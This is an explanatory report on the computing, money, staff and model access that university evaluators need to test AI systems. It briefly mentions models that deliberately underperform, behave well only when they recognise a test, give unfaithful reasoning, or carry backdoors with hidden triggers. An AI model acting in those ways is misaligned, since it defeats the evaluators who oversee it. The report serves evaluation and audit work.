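Gofman and Jin found that after AI professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for the departures of tenured professors and of professors at top universities. Their preferred explanation is that the students learned less about AI. If so, the departures should also reduce the number of people who can evaluate a model, although nobody has measured that. The decline in start-ups may also partly reflect the loss of professors' contacts with investors, which evaluators would not need.

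When a professor leaves for industry, the loss of future graduates takes years to appear. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source model, before Koyejo went to Meta. In July it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching. Students well into a doctorate can usually finish it with another supervisor, but the students who never start are harder to notice. A doctorate in computing takes five or six years, so if in 2026 a department lost its only specialist in testing AI systems, the shortage of graduates would appear in 2031 and 2032.

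## The computing gap, and how much computing an evaluation needs

Computing power helps draw professors such as Anca Dragan to AI companies, which have far more of it than universities and are widening their lead. But the companies bought it to build models and serve customers, and most tests of a model need only a tiny fraction of it. A university team with a modest grant can afford the computing for many useful tests, although studying the inner workings of the largest open-weight models would strain most academic budgets.

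### How large the gap is

In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65% of large machine learning models. By the early 2020s, their share had fallen to about 10%. Besiroglu and colleagues got these figures from a dataset of 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute put it in the top quarter of models from around the same time. Teams made up only of company researchers built about 81% of the large models in 2022.

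The difference was greatest for models trained on huge amounts of raw data, such as language models. The largest such model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government lab, but used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest industry model.

Universities now build hardly any notable AI models on their own. According to Stanford HAI, companies built 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. Other organisations built the remaining two. The universities' 1% share does not show a fall from 10%, because the 10% figure is for large models, not notable ones. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, choose the notable models by hand, for reasons such as an advance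 on the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations, so the list can include small models and omit large ones.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, estimated how fast high-performance computing (HPC) is growing in three parts of the US economy. The last column shows the total growth over five years if each rate held.

| Sector | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
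|---|---|---|
| Universities | about 18% | 2.3-fold |
| National laboratories and centres | about 43% | 6-fold |
| Industry | about 78% | 18-fold |

The growth compounds, so the figure for universities is 1.18 to the fifth power. If all three rates held, industry's lead over universities would grow nearly eightfold in five years.

A professor can also use computers outside the university, though. Shu and colleagues' national category includes the centres that the National Science Foundation funds for researchers across the country, so a university team may benefit from the 43% as well as the 18%. Their figures also leave out small clusters and temporary cloud credits, either of which might be enough for an evaluator.

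The 78% annual growth rate is probably too low for the companies that build frontier systems, because the industrial category also includes supercomputers at aerospace, energy and drug companies. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, capacity grows 36-fold in three years, compared with less than sixfold at 78% a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

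Shu and colleagues describe a $45 million computer with 760 chips of the H100's generation that Texas A&M University was buying in 2025. They expected it to be one of the most powerful AI computers at any North American university. The world's AI computing capacity is about 22,500 times that of this machine.

Companies use much of that capacity to answer customers' questions rather than for research, so comparisons of total capacity overstate the gap between a company's researchers and a university's. To work out by how much, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its computing among uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development, and includes a snapshot of the company's figures.

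### From less computing to less scrutiny

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson had already written about the divide in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). Besiroglu and colleagues thought that nobody had given a comprehensive account of its consequences, and they predicted that influential models would get less scrutiny. They reasoned that companies train the largest models because universities can't afford to, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep models and code private, which leaves outsiders less to examine. They also thought that companies test their own products but might not test them enough, because customers and regulators understand the risks too poorly to put much pressure on them.

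Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether researchers had released their code for 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. All-academic teams did so about 81% of the time. The statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for all-industry teams, although with only 94 papers that estimate is rough.

They did not count evaluations, so the fall in scrutiny remained a prediction, and one of their own findings is evidence against it. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that many academic groups could not have afforded to train. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Google had paid for the original training, so others could examine the model cheaply.

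A lack of computing power for training hinders scrutiny much less when the developer releases the model's weights. If Google had kept BERT private, more chips would have let some outside researchers train a similar model, but they still couldn't have identified the flaws in Google's.

### Whether researchers are short of computing

AI researchers tend to put people ahead of computing when asked what their projects need. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two-thirds of them academics. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first spend the money on hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy computing. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important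 to its success, while 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating.

Gelles and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between academics and company researchers in the hours of chip time their most demanding projects used. This is surprising, given the size of the gap in total computing. Perhaps very few company researchers work on the giant training runs, and the rest use about as much computing as academics do. The academics may also have used slower chips.

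The survey is limited evidence because it dates from a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and because researchers choose projects that fit the computing they have, then truthfully report that computing isn't holding them back. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." The respondents who already used the most computing were the most worried about getting enough of it, especially the academics among them. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing. For an evaluator, that could mean testing three models instead of ten, which a survey of this kind would not reveal.

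*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses. About three-quarters had an academic as senior author. Among accepted papers that gave the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, the median was four.

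Of the studies cited here, Hao and colleagues come closest to measuring how much computing evaluators need, because they compared different types of research. Papers about pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers about later training or about running finished models. They found no other significant differences, including for new benchmarks and systematic studies of existing models, the types of research most like evaluation.

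But only about one paper in six reported the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, compared their answers with their papers, and found that 46% had used more GPUs than they had reported, often for experiments left out of the final version. A count of GPUs also misses an important way of testing models, which is to send questions to a company's model over the internet. The evaluator then uses the company's chips and pays by the word, so the study may need no GPUs of its own and still cost thousands of dollars.

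*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported GPU power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for differences such as topic and year, papers with ten times as much GPU power ranked, on average, only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

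They also found that the median paper's hardware had become nearly 14 times faster, from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. Most of the increase came from researchers moving to newer chips. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four Nvidia A100 chips, which fits the median of four GPUs that Hao and colleagues found. The typical language researcher seems to have kept up better than the growth of campus supercomputers would suggest, although the sample includes company papers.

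None of this research measured evaluation. Gelles and colleagues asked researchers what held them back, Hao and colleagues looked at publication and citations, and Chen and colleagues looked at citations and awards. An evaluation could persuade a company to fix a dangerous flaw and still receive few citations. If a team abandons a study because it can't afford the computing, the study won't appear in publication or citation counts.

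### What different tests cost

Adding up what particular tests cost is more informative. The table gives rough computing costs, excluding salaries, for five kinds of work. For work that needs its own chips, the costs are based on a university renting H100s at $3 an hour each.

| Type of work | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mid-sized open-weight model once, on a small dataset | $9 |
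| One attempt by an AI agent at a very hard hacking test | $168 |
| One pass through a software-engineering benchmark | several hundred dollars to over $2,200 |
| Studying the internals of a very large open-weight model for a month | $69,000 |
| Reproducing a large training run | $200 million |

The benchmark prices come from *EarlyEval*. The evaluator pays the developer for the model's answers and needs little more than a laptop to score them.

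**Retraining.** An evaluator might retrain a copy of an open-weight model to see whether a little extra training removes its safeguards. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. In practice, an H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so the job takes about three hours of one chip's time and costs about $9. The model is too big for one chip, so the team would have to spread it over several for a shorter time, and the first few attempts would probably go wrong. Even so, 100 attempts would cost less than $1,000. Training a model by trial and error on long tasks would cost far more, because the model has to generate a lot of text as it learns.

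**Studying internals.** Researchers studying how a model arrives at its answers record its internal activity as it runs, or alter that activity and see what changes. To do this, they need all the model's weights in the memory of chips they control. According to Stanford HAI, the largest model sizes that developers report have stayed near a trillion weights for three years. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the team would need four servers, or 32 chips, which cost about $2,300 a day, or $69,000 a month. Storing the weights less precisely, at one byte each, would halve the cost.

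Few researchers have that much hardware. Chen and colleagues found that only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs had used nine or more. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which is too little for a model with a trillion weights, even at one byte each. A group with eight chips can study a smaller model instead, but then it has to guess whether the findings apply to the larger one, so the lack of computing limits what outsiders can learn. If the larger model is closed, the group also needs the developer's permission.

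**Reproducing a training run.** At the same speed and price, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million chip-hours and cost a little over $200 million. The Texas A&M machine would need about ten years to do it. According to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Claude Sonnet 3.7 used less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Even that cost is far beyond a normal research grant, and money alone wouldn't be enough, because the leading companies don't publish their data or methods.

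Evaluators rarely need to reproduce a training run. Someone who wants to know whether a product gives dangerous advice can test the product. Repeating the training would help show why a model behaves as it does, for example whether a particular kind of reward taught it to deceive people. Researchers usually study such questions by training two small models that differ only in the reward, and accept that a large model might behave differently.

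### A budget for a hard test

The hacking test in the table comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, for AI agents to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the median cost of an attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Suppose that a university wanted to run a test of this size on ten similar models, with 20 attempts each:

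10 models × 20 attempts × $168 = $33,600

A doctoral student couldn't pay for this personally, but many research grants could cover it. The university would need no chips of its own.

The actual cost could easily be higher, because a few very long attempts would raise the total without changing the median. Costs do vary between attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the model's fastest attempt cost only about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, whereas a weaker model might keep trying until the evaluators stopped it, so its failures could cost more than another model's successes.

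One success is enough to show that a model can break into the network, but showing that it almost never succeeds takes far more attempts. A model that succeeds 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so after 20 failures an evaluator can be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below 14%. To be as confident that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 for one model and $500,000 for ten. A company or government institute might pay that without much trouble, but it would be a large grant for most university groups, so outsiders can least afford to check the most reassuring results, those showing that a model almost never succeeds.

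### Falling prices, longer tasks and salaries

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the computing cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas the average rate would have produced at most a 47-fold drop in that time.

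If the cost of the hacking test fell at the average rate, the $33,600 budget would shrink to about $2,600 in a year. But that would pay for testing models about as capable as this year's. Evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, which usually cost more to run, and to give them harder tasks because the old tasks have become too easy. AISI, for example, built a series of harder networks after a model completed an earlier one in April 2026.

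Harder tasks are usually longer, and an agent's costs can rise faster than the length of its task. At each step, the agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and the model processes the whole record of the task so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth, or about 5 million in all. A task with 200 steps requires about 20 million, so doubling the length quadruples the number of tokens processed. In the worst case, a task 3.6 times as long would cancel out a 13-fold fall in price. The increase is normally smaller, because developers charge less for text already processed and agents can replace old parts of the record with a summary.

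Falling computing prices also don't reduce salaries, which can be the larger expense. Experts spent five months building AISI's hacking test, according to Faisal. If there were four of them, each costing $150,000 a year including overheads (both numbers are guesses), their work would have cost $250,000, more than seven times the computing budget for ten models. AI agents may be able to do more of the building in future, but somebody will still have to check that a test measures what it should.

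A university could avoid most of this expense by using a test someone else had built. But if the builders publish the test, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a model could score well because it had seen the answers. If they keep it private, the university can't use it without their help. An evaluator with a large computing budget and no skilled staff would have to rely on public tests, and might not notice when one was no longer reliable. This fits what Gelles and colleagues heard from researchers in 2022, most of whom would have spent extra money on people first.

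### Training compute that outsiders can't measure

More computing would not help outsiders learn some basic facts about the models they test. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high. He disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

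Outsiders have to estimate training compute because companies usually keep it secret. According to Stanford HAI, if the developer has revealed enough, Epoch AI works from the hardware and how long it ran, or counts the operations that the model's design and training data would require. Otherwise, it may infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

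Estimates of compute based on benchmark scores will tend to be too high for a company that has become unusually efficient. If Anthropic found a way to train equally good models with a third of the usual compute, an estimate that assumed normal efficiency would be three times too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so this effect may partly explain the mistaken estimates.

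These errors matter in practice because some proposed AI regulations apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. Under either threshold, an outsider who doesn't know a model's training compute can't tell whether the rule covers it.

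Kaplan's statement is hard for outsiders to check. A university could run every Claude model through every public benchmark and still not know how many operations Anthropic used to train each one. To find out, it would have to see the company's records.

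## Shared public computing for researchers

A university team that wanted to study the internals of a trillion-weight open model would need about 32 chips, which together cost $69,000 a month to rent. Several governments now offer researchers free time on publicly funded supercomputers, and a fairly ordinary award would cover a month's use of that many chips. These machines are small compared with the AI companies' data centres, but they are big enough for many evaluations. The main limitation of free computing time is that it doesn't pay evaluators' salaries or give them access to models that companies keep closed.

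### How a researcher gets time

Researchers get time on shared public computers much as they get time on large telescopes. The public pays for the machine, researchers write proposals to use it, and reviewers choose among the proposals. Computer time is measured in GPU hours instead of nights. One GPU hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the US version, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), as a pilot in January 2024 to connect researchers with machines that federal agencies already supported and with computing that companies donated. NAIRR has no computer of its own. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. The team must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, such as a university or a non-profit, and some companies qualify. It submits a proposal of up to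 three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, wait another one to three weeks for access, and have up to a year to use their computing time.

Users must make their results openly available, which suits independent evaluators. But a decision on access can take up to three months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Small projects can use a quicker route, with a decision within two weeks and up to three months of use.

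In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present two teaching examples of requests they rate as excellent. One is for 50,000 GPU hours, plus 25,000 hours on another kind of chip, for 200 training runs. On suitable chips, 50,000 GPU hours would be enough to study the trillion-weight model for about two months. The other is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year, to answer questions from visitors to a research community's website. The same credit would pay for about 95 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. As teaching examples, the requests show what an applicant can reasonably ask for rather than what the average project gets.

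### The American resource and its donors

The pilot has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Much of the computing it advertised came from companies. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud service, and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave one million GPU hours, worth about $3 million at $3 an hour.

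Two frontier developers offered access to their models. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. The full amount would pay for about 20 tests of 300 attempts each, and a test needs that many attempts to show that a model almost never breaks into the simulated network. Anthropic offered 10 researchers access to Claude, but for projects related to climate change.

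Donations can also stop. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause". All three were still on pause in January 2026, according to Dahan and colleagues, so researchers applying that month couldn't use them. The companies may have already given everything they promised.

The donors also help allocate the resources, since the committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative of every provider. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners. A professor planning a test that could reflect badly on a company's model can therefore keep the proposal from that company, but only by giving up the donated credits that might have paid for the test.

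In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre for NAIRR, and a year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, as Bruch (2026) reports. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is its partner. The money pays for coordinating the providers, running the application website and helping users. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre may not spend it on research projects or on the main hardware that researchers use. Even if all of it had gone on renting H100s at $3 an hour, it would have paid for only about 270 chips running continuously for the five years.

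NAIRR's future is more secure than it was, but not settled. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. Congress has not established it in law, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026, according to MeriTalk. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency funds the operations centre from its normal appropriations. NSF could therefore shrink NAIRR when its budget is tight, without Congress repealing a law.

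### Evaluation on American machines

Evaluation is an eligible use of NAIRR and was at first a high priority. The pilot's first call for proposals, in early 2024, gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", according to NSF. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* reports that the first projects included work on the safety and security of language models. One early award went to Srikumar at the University of Utah, who proposed to test the accuracy, robustness and bias of compressed language models, which need less memory than the originals. This evaluation is useful because compression could damage a model in ways that its developer never tested, and researchers can do it without a company's permission if the model is open-weight.

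The NAIRR Pilot's priorities have since changed. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as one of the focus areas in May 2024. By September 2025 the focus areas no longer included the word "safety", and the closest one combined methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust". Evaluators can still make a good case under that heading, since Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust as an example use of the resource.

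NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of each of its 800 projects, so someone could count how many are evaluations. That count would be a better guide to NAIRR's value for independent testing than the total number of projects.

### The British, European and New York facilities

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns computers at two sites. The larger is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, from the same generation as the H100. In October 2026, a new machine at Cambridge, Zenith, replaced an older one in the scheme, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The government will have spent over £350 million on the two sites by 2030 and has promised another £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold.

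The EU and European countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It runs a network of AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use them. The most powerful machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips and cost about €500 million.

The table compares H100-generation chips only. The last column shows what each would deliver if every chip ran all year.

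| Facility | Chips | GPU hours a year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, federally supported machines | 1,360 | 12 million | $35 million over five years, excluding chips |
| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 48 million | over £350 million by 2030, including the Cambridge site |
| EU, JUPITER | about 24,000 | 210 million | about €500 million |

NAIRR ranks last partly because the table omits its donated computing and about 2,100 older chips. However, its users share the federal machines with other programmes, so it cannot allocate all 12 million hours. JUPITER is only one of the EU's machines, and Germany, which paid for half of it, gets a share of its time.

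New York State's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes, began in 2024 with over $400 million of public and private money, not far below what the UK is spending on its two sites. Its members share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Its stated purpose is AI research for the public good, which could easily include evaluation, but it mainly serves researchers at its member institutions.

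British researchers can get a lot of computing time if their work fits the government's priorities. In 2026 the government offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of a year's capacity, through its *AI open access call*. Projects could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and the organisers could use a partly random draw to choose among the good ones. One criterion was alignment with the priority areas, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The rules didn't exclude a project testing whether chatbots give dangerous advice, but its applicants would have had to frame it as work in one of those areas for it to score well.

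The award sizes also suit evaluators poorly. Studying the trillion-weight model for a month takes about 23,000 GPU hours. The British entry-level route offers up to 10,000 hours, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, while the open access call has a minimum of more than twice what the study needs. A third route offers 20,000 hours, but only to small and medium-sized businesses. The entry-level route does cover benchmarking, but benchmarking here means testing how well an applicant's own code runs before they request more time.

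The government's own evaluators had separate access to Isambard. Slides from the University of Bristol (2024) on how Isambard's capacity would be allocated list the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) alongside the public schemes and the university's own share. Public computing in the UK may therefore have helped evaluation in government more than in universities.

The EU's rules are broader. Academics, research institutes, public authorities and companies can all apply to its scheme for science and collaborative AI projects, according to EuroHPC JU. In 2025, such a project could receive 20,000 to 90,000 node hours (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A node is a server that typically holds four GPUs, so this is roughly 80,000 to 360,000 GPU hours. The scheme covers the development and use of AI in EU-funded programmes, which could include evaluation but doesn't prioritise it. Industrial projects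 can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, and small AI companies pay nothing (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

### Apertus, a model that outsiders can examine

Researchers can also use a public supercomputer to build a model for outsiders to study. In Switzerland, two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the model on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger version took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of a 10²⁶-operation run.

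Most open-weight models come without their training data. The Apertus developers published the weights, the training code, the scripts for preparing the data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This lets outsiders answer questions they couldn't settle from the weights alone. If Apertus scores well on a test, they can search the training data for the answers. If it gives a harmful reply, they can compare checkpoints to see roughly when the behaviour appeared. The developers also planted synthetic texts in the training data for research on memorisation and data poisoning, so researchers can test new methods of detecting either one against known answers.

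A recent experiment on OLMo 2, a fully open American model, shows why openness matters for evaluation. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examines how well someone can tell from a finished model whether it trained on a particular document. The researchers repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with 12,414 extra copies of documents inserted at chosen positions, and used the developer's own run as the control. With a closed model, they would have had neither the original data nor the control.

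Even Apertus doesn't let outsiders check everything. Repeating its training with the same data and code won't produce exactly the same weights, because training involves small random differences. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore can't be certain that the published recipe produced the published model. It presents a model whose every training operation anyone can verify, though that model is far smaller than Apertus.

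The larger problem is that Apertus isn't a frontier model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes adding images and audio to the model, reports that fully open models still trail open-weight ones and that the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

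How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If Apertus failed the hacking test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed every time, the result would provide no information about GPT-6.2 Astra. A finding about how models memorise text is more likely to apply to closed models, though a company may train its models differently enough to change it. Methods probably transfer best. A team can develop a technique on Apertus, where it can check the answers, and then try it on a closed model, where it can't. But if the technique needs the model's internal activity, the team will have to persuade the company to give it access.

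Developing public models also takes up computing that evaluators could use. CSCS put over 10 million GPU hours into Apertus and research on more specialised models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. That equals about 36 years of continuous use of the 32 chips in the earlier example. Using this much computing is easier to justify if many people use the result, and since July 2026 CSCS has offered its users, including Swiss academics, a service for running Apertus without setting it up themselves.

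### Size, donations and closed models

The simplest objection to public computing is that there is too little of it. The chips in the table add up to less than 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Expanding the British resource twentyfold in five years would mean growing it about 1.8-fold a year. The world's capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and if that continued, the British resource's share would fall even if the government met its target.

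Evaluation needs only a small fraction of a developer's computing, so this objection is much less serious for evaluation than it would be for building rivals to the companies' models. Isambard-AI alone has enough chips for 170 teams to study trillion-weight models at the same time, and there may not be 170 teams in the world with the skill to do it. The sixth of its capacity offered in the 2026 call would have been enough for 28 teams all year. Evaluators are more likely to be denied time because fusion and medicine get priority than because the machine is too small.

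Skilled staff are harder to find than chips, and the public schemes do little to help researchers hire them. The British call for applications provides no money, so a professor who wins a million GPU hours still needs a grant to pay the people who will use them.

Dependence on donors is a more serious problem, particularly in the United States. It matters little when the donor is a cloud company with no frontier model of its own, but when OpenAI supplies the credits for testing its own models, the company can decide how much testing to pay for and can end the arrangement after a bad result. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this with NAIRR, but researchers who rely on the credits have reason to be careful about what they publish.

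A government could remove much of this dependence by buying the credits and giving them to evaluators, as it already does with GPU hours. A hacking test of ten models costs $33,600, so $1 million a year would pay for about 30 such studies. The $1 million is a seventh of the average annual budget of NAIRR's operations centre.

Paying for the credits would not oblige a company to accept the evaluator as a customer or to reveal anything beyond the model's answers. GPU hours are even less useful for studying a closed model, because even a researcher with access to all of Isambard-AI would have no weights to load onto it.

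## Access to models: what outsiders can see and test

A company that keeps its model's weights secret decides how much anyone else can learn about the model. Most outside researchers can only send questions and read the answers. That is enough for many tests, but it rarely explains why a model behaves as it does and can't establish that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Companies could show researchers much more without handing over the weights, but so far their open programmes for researchers mostly offer discounts on models that anyone can buy.

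### What each kind of access allows

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. What the team can find out depends on its access to the model.

| Access | Question the team can answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | What happens when an ordinary user asks for help? |
| The programming interface | How often does the model help, across thousands of requests? |
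| A version with the safeguards removed | How much could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail because the task was too hard, or because it held back? |
| The ability to retrain the model | Could a little extra training bring out an ability that the developer had suppressed? |
| Internal activity | Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? |
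| Full weights | Any of the above, using methods for which the company has built no interface |
| Documents about training | Did the developer train the model on hacking material, and what did its own tests find? |

Testing the public product gives the most realistic results, but outside evaluators can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Longpre, Kapoor et al. (2024) list this problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* among the difficulties they and their colleagues had in testing closed systems.

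An application programming interface (API) lets the team's own software send the questions, so the team can measure how often something happens. Some APIs also reveal the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. If a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 10,000 times, the team would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With the probabilities, it has to ask only once. For a longer answer, the team multiplies the probabilities of the tokens:

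P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

This gives the probability of one exact wording, so it is less useful when a model could phrase the same bad advice in many ways.

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some keep a "helpful-only" version without that training. If the helpful-only version can't break into a test network, an attacker who gets past the public version's safeguards gains little. If it can, the public's safety depends on the safeguards, so evaluators know to test those next.

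Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, though the company may hide this text from users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it can reveal when a model understood a task but deliberately underperformed. But evaluators can't assume the text is accurate, because a model's account of its reasoning often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

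Testing a model after retraining it, or fine-tuning it, matters because the model may keep an ability that its developer has trained it not to use. The results are most relevant when customers can retrain the model too, because its weights are public or the company sells retraining as a service.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how access to a model's internal activity can help an auditor check whether the model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Without that access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but might not cover the right topics. With it, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the numbers inside the model. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics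 and so can't be pandering to them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model might store the information in a form that the classifier can't read.

An auditor who can run any process on a model gains very little from also having its full weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would give auditors this access while the weights stayed on the company's servers. In their comparison of techniques, the only thing an auditor using the interface couldn't do was copy the weights.

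Outside researchers can learn things from documents that they can't learn by testing a model, such as how it was trained. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. After publication, the researcher learned that the developer hadn't used the method on that model, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

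### Whether questions and answers are enough

Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect or modify its weights and internal activity, and grey-box access is anything in between. These definitions vary. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access or something very close to it.

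Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box audit can prove that a model has a flaw but not that it has none. Nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. For example, they could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. An auditor with white-box access can guess less by calculating how each small change to an input would affect the chance of failure and searching in the most promising direction. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

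There is also a reasonable case for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it shows how a system actually behaves and can be used on systems of any design. It also carries fewer risks than deeper access. When Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers in 2023, those working on evaluation said they could learn a lot from inputs and outputs alone. Several doubted that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity would soon be reliable enough for safety decisions.

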